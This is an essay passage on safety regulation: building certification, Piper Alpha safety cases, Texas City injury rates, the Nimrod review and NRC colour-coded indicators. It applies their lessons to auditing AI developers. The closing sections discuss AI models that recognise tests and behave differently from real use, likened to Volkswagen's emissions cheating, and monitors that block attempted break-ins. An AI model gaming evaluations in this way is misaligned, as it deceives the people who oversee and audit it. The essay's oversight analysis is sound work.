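The government is now loosening some controls again. New Zealand Government's *Skilled plumbers and drainlayers scheme expands* (2026) describes a proposal to let approved plumbers certify most of their own work in homes. A separate bill would make each party liable only for its share of a defect. Fee Langstone's *Building Amendment Bill* (2026), a law firm's article, points out that owners would then bear the risk of a liable party being insolvent. If a builder, an architect and a council were equally responsible for a $300,000 loss and the builder was bankrupt, the owner would be $100,000 short. To cover such losses, the bill would require warranties on most new homes and insurance for designers, according to New Zealand Government's *Landmark bill to improve the building system and boost growth* (2026).

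### Piper Alpha and the offshore safety case

The Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Workers had removed a pump's safety valve to check it and put a metal disc in its place. The next crew started the pump without knowing this, because of failures in the shift handover and the work permit system, and leaking gas caught fire. The Press and Journal reports that managers had also missed warning signs in the months and years before.

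The Department of Energy inspected the platform regularly, found faults, and successfully prosecuted the operator, Occidental, over some of them. But Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, found that the inspection system put too little emphasis on how Occidental managed safety, according to a government statement in Hansard (1990). An inspector who can see a corroded pipe during a visit still can't see whether the night shift will be told about a missing valve.

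Cullen proposed that each operator write a safety case and that the regulator continuously review it. The new rules took effect from May 1993. Operators had as much freedom over methods as New Zealand's builders, but had to explain their reasoning to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which assessed each case. Officials had forecast that compliance would cost the industry £1.2 billion to £2 billion, and the actual cost was near the lower end.

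Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* reports that HSE assessed 225 safety cases for existing installations by November 1995 and refused none. HSE accepted many of them only after operators had committed to major improvements, so the lack of refusals doesn't show that its reviews were lax. Someone auditing an AI developer's review board should therefore ask what changes it forced as well as how many releases it blocked.

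HSE's parent body estimated that the regime had cut the average risk to an individual worker by about 70 per cent. The figures came from a sample of operators, each of which had just had to persuade the regulator that its platforms were safe. The estimate is reasonable evidence that companies found and fixed hazards, but weak evidence for the exact percentage.

The accident record can't confirm it either. No British platform has since had a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha, but if such disasters happened on average once every 25 years, there would still be a 22 per cent chance of none in the 38 years to 2026. Oil and gas leaks happen often enough to show a trend, so HSE also collects records of them.

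A safety case can go out of date without any change to the document. HSE's *An evaluation of current legislative requirements for verification of elements* describes a requirement, added in Britain in 1996, for an independent, competent person to verify safety-critical equipment. Even so, inspectors in a later programme found that companies were tolerating degraded barriers against major accidents instead of repairing them, and that job cuts had reduced skills (HSM's *Offshore industry benefits from HSE inspection programme*). HSE's *Post Implementation Review* (2020) recommended keeping the regulations. In a speech marking 30 years since the Piper Alpha disaster, Cullen said he was struck by how often warning signs had come before major accidents.

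### Texas City and the injury rate

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. An instrument showed the level falling while it was rising. The liquid overflowed and its vapour ignited, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

The refinery's injury rate had been low. Such rates mostly count common accidents like falls, cuts and strains, so even an accurate rate can mislead people about the risk of a rare disaster. Suppose a refinery with 2,000 workers halves its injuries from 20 a year to 10 with better handrails and boots. If one of its towers has a 2 per cent chance of overflowing each year, there is about a 90 per cent chance that it won't overflow for five years. In that case, the injury rate will improve even though the risk of an overflow hasn't changed.

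The US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated the explosion, concluded in 2007 that relying on the injury rate had given BP a false picture of the danger. Major accidents at the site had killed three people in 2004 alone. A panel under James Baker, the former secretary of state, similarly found that BP had mistaken better injury rates for good control of its processes. The national workplace safety regulator also concentrated its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates, so it was unlikely to inspect a refinery with few injuries but badly maintained instruments.

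Both investigations recommended indicators of process safety, meaning control over fires, explosions and toxic releases. The American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, published a standard in 2010 that sorts them into four tiers:

- leaks with serious consequences;
- smaller leaks;
- occasions when a process went outside its safe limits or a safety device had to act;
- weaknesses in management, such as overdue inspections.

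Events in the lower tiers are more frequent, so trends appear sooner. They are also further from the disaster and easier to manipulate, since a manager can eliminate overdue inspections by moving the deadlines. Companies use these tiers mainly internally. The standard provides for public reporting of the first two tiers, so outsiders get the figures in which trends take longest to appear.

An AI developer could use a similar scheme. A break-in at another company would belong in the first tier, and an attempt that a monitor blocked would belong in the third. The fourth would include alerts that staff hadn't reviewed on time. Blocked attempts might rise because models got worse or because monitors got better, so an auditor would need to know whether the monitoring system had changed.

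### The Nimrod safety case

Cullen's method didn't protect people when those involved didn't take it seriously. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably touched a very hot pipe, a hazard that had been in the design for decades.

The Nimrod already had a safety case, which the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. In 2009 Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who reviewed the accident for the government, found that the work was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. By his account, BAE had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified", without making this clear to the ministry. QinetiQ had failed to check the work properly, and the ministry's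 team had not supervised it adequately.

Haddon-Cave traced much of this to an assumption that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. People who believe that will treat a safety case as a description of what they already know. The aircraft's record was also weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, partly because in-flight refuelling had become much more frequent since its early years.

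Offshore, HSE was independent of the oil companies and could refuse to accept a safety case. The Nimrod's arrangements also had an operator, a safety case and an outside check on paper, but the ministry owned the aircraft, paid for the safety case and judged whether it was good enough. Britain created a separate Military Aviation Authority in 2010 in response to the review. Haddon-Cave also wanted shorter documents, which he proposed to call "risk cases", written by people who know the aircraft and use them every day.

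A long safety case has more places where its authors can leave an awkward question unanswered. A reviewer could start by picking 20 hazards at random from the hazard list and asking who closed each one and on what evidence. If 40 per cent of the hazards were still open, the sample would almost certainly include some of them.

### Colour-coded oversight of nuclear reactors

Since 2000 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used performance indicators and inspections together. Under its Reactor Oversight Process, each plant reports quarterly figures on matters such as unplanned shutdowns, the availability of emergency equipment, and workers' exposure to radiation. The NRC rates each figure by colour. It also sends inspectors, some based permanently at the plant, and rates each problem they find by colour according to how much it adds to the risk. The table shows the thresholds for unplanned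 shutdowns and for findings about the risk of damage to the reactor core.

| Colour | Unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation | Extra risk of core damage per year from an inspection finding |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 or fewer | Below 1 in a million |
| White | More than 3 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | More than 6 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 25 | Above 1 in 10,000 |

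A plant with only green results gets the standard programme of inspections. White, yellow and red results lead to more inspections, and a plant with several serious problems may have to shut down. Managers therefore know in advance what will follow from a bad result, and the NRC has less room to be lenient with a favoured company.

Critics object that nearly all the indicator readings are green. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2006 that less than 1 per cent of readings since 2001 had been outside the green band. Plants may be well run, the thresholds may be too generous, or managers may have learned to keep each figure just inside the limit. Some people in the industry also worried that counting manual shutdowns would make operators hesitate to shut a plant down.

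Suppose well-run plants report green 99.5 per cent of the time and badly run ones 97 per cent. A green reading is then almost no evidence that a plant is well run, but a badly run plant is six times as likely as a well-run one to report a colour other than green.

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had green indicators even though leaking acid had eaten a football-sized cavity into the lid of its reactor vessel. When workers found the cavity in March 2002, only a thin steel lining still held in the high-pressure cooling water. The indicators had stayed green because none of them measured corrosion of the lid. Inspectors could have caught the problem but also missed it, although the NRC knew that similar reactors had cracks in the same area. The NRC then ordered closer inspection of reactor lids, and in 2006 it gave more weight to safety culture, including whether staff raise problems and managers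 act on them.

May (2007), in *Regulatory regimes and accountability*, compared nuclear regulation with the regulation of buildings and food. He found weaknesses in accountability wherever regulators had switched from prescribing actions to judging results or management systems, and he warned of subtle forms of regulatory capture. A regulator that depends on a company's figures and explanations can gradually adopt the company's view of what is normal. Stationing inspectors at the plant reduces dependence on reported figures but increases contact with the staff.

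### The corrections, and where AI differs

| Case | What the regulator relied on | Gaming or blind spot | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Emissions in a published laboratory test | Software recognised the test | Unannounced test conditions in the US; road tests in Europe |
| New Zealand homes | A certifier's judgement that a building would meet the code | No definite criteria for damp, and leaks that appeared years later | Treated timber, wall cavities, accreditation and licences |
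| Piper Alpha | Inspections of the platform | Poor handovers and work permits | Safety cases, then independent verification of critical equipment |
| Texas City | Injury rates, as a guide to where to inspect | Rare explosions hardly affect the rate | Indicators of leaks, near misses and overdue maintenance |
| Nimrod | A completed safety case | Authors and reviewers assumed that the aircraft was safe | A separate regulator; shorter cases by people who know the aircraft |
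| US reactors | Coloured indicators and inspections | Nearly all readings were green, and none covered a corroding lid | New inspections and more attention to safety culture |

In most of these cases, the correction followed an accident or a scandal that investigators could study. Cullen used the destruction of one platform, Piper Alpha, to write rules for hundreds of others with similar pumps, pipes and shift patterns. AI developers have had incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, but no catastrophe of that kind, and the lessons from one generation of models may not apply to the next. But unlike Cullen, who could not replay the accident, developers can rerun a model hundreds of times from the moment before it went wrong, as Anthropic did after its break-ins.

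AI also changes faster than these regulators worked. Five years passed between Cullen's report and HSE's acceptance of the 225 safety cases, and New Zealand's code had been in force for nine years when the inquiry into leaks began. A frontier developer may replace its best model within months. A regulator could keep pace only if developers reused the parts of a safety case that hadn't changed, such as the description of the data centre's security, and reviewers concentrated on the parts that had. But it would be difficult even to identify the unchanged parts after a model was retrained.

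The Volkswagen case is the closest to evaluation awareness in AI models, but engineers designed the cheating there. They left code and documents, and some of those responsible went to prison. A model can learn to recognise tests without anybody at the company intending it, so investigators might find no instruction to cheat and no culprit. Unannounced tests would help less than they did with cars, because a capable model may recognise an artificial situation even if it has never encountered it before.

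A regulator could still copy the researchers in West Virginia by comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. If a model took harmful actions in 1 of every 1,000 test tasks but in 15 of every 1,000 similar tasks for customers, the regulator could restrict it without knowing why the rates differed. The researchers used three cars and portable instruments for their comparison. The records of an AI model's real use belong to the developer and its customers, so an outsider would first need the right to see them.
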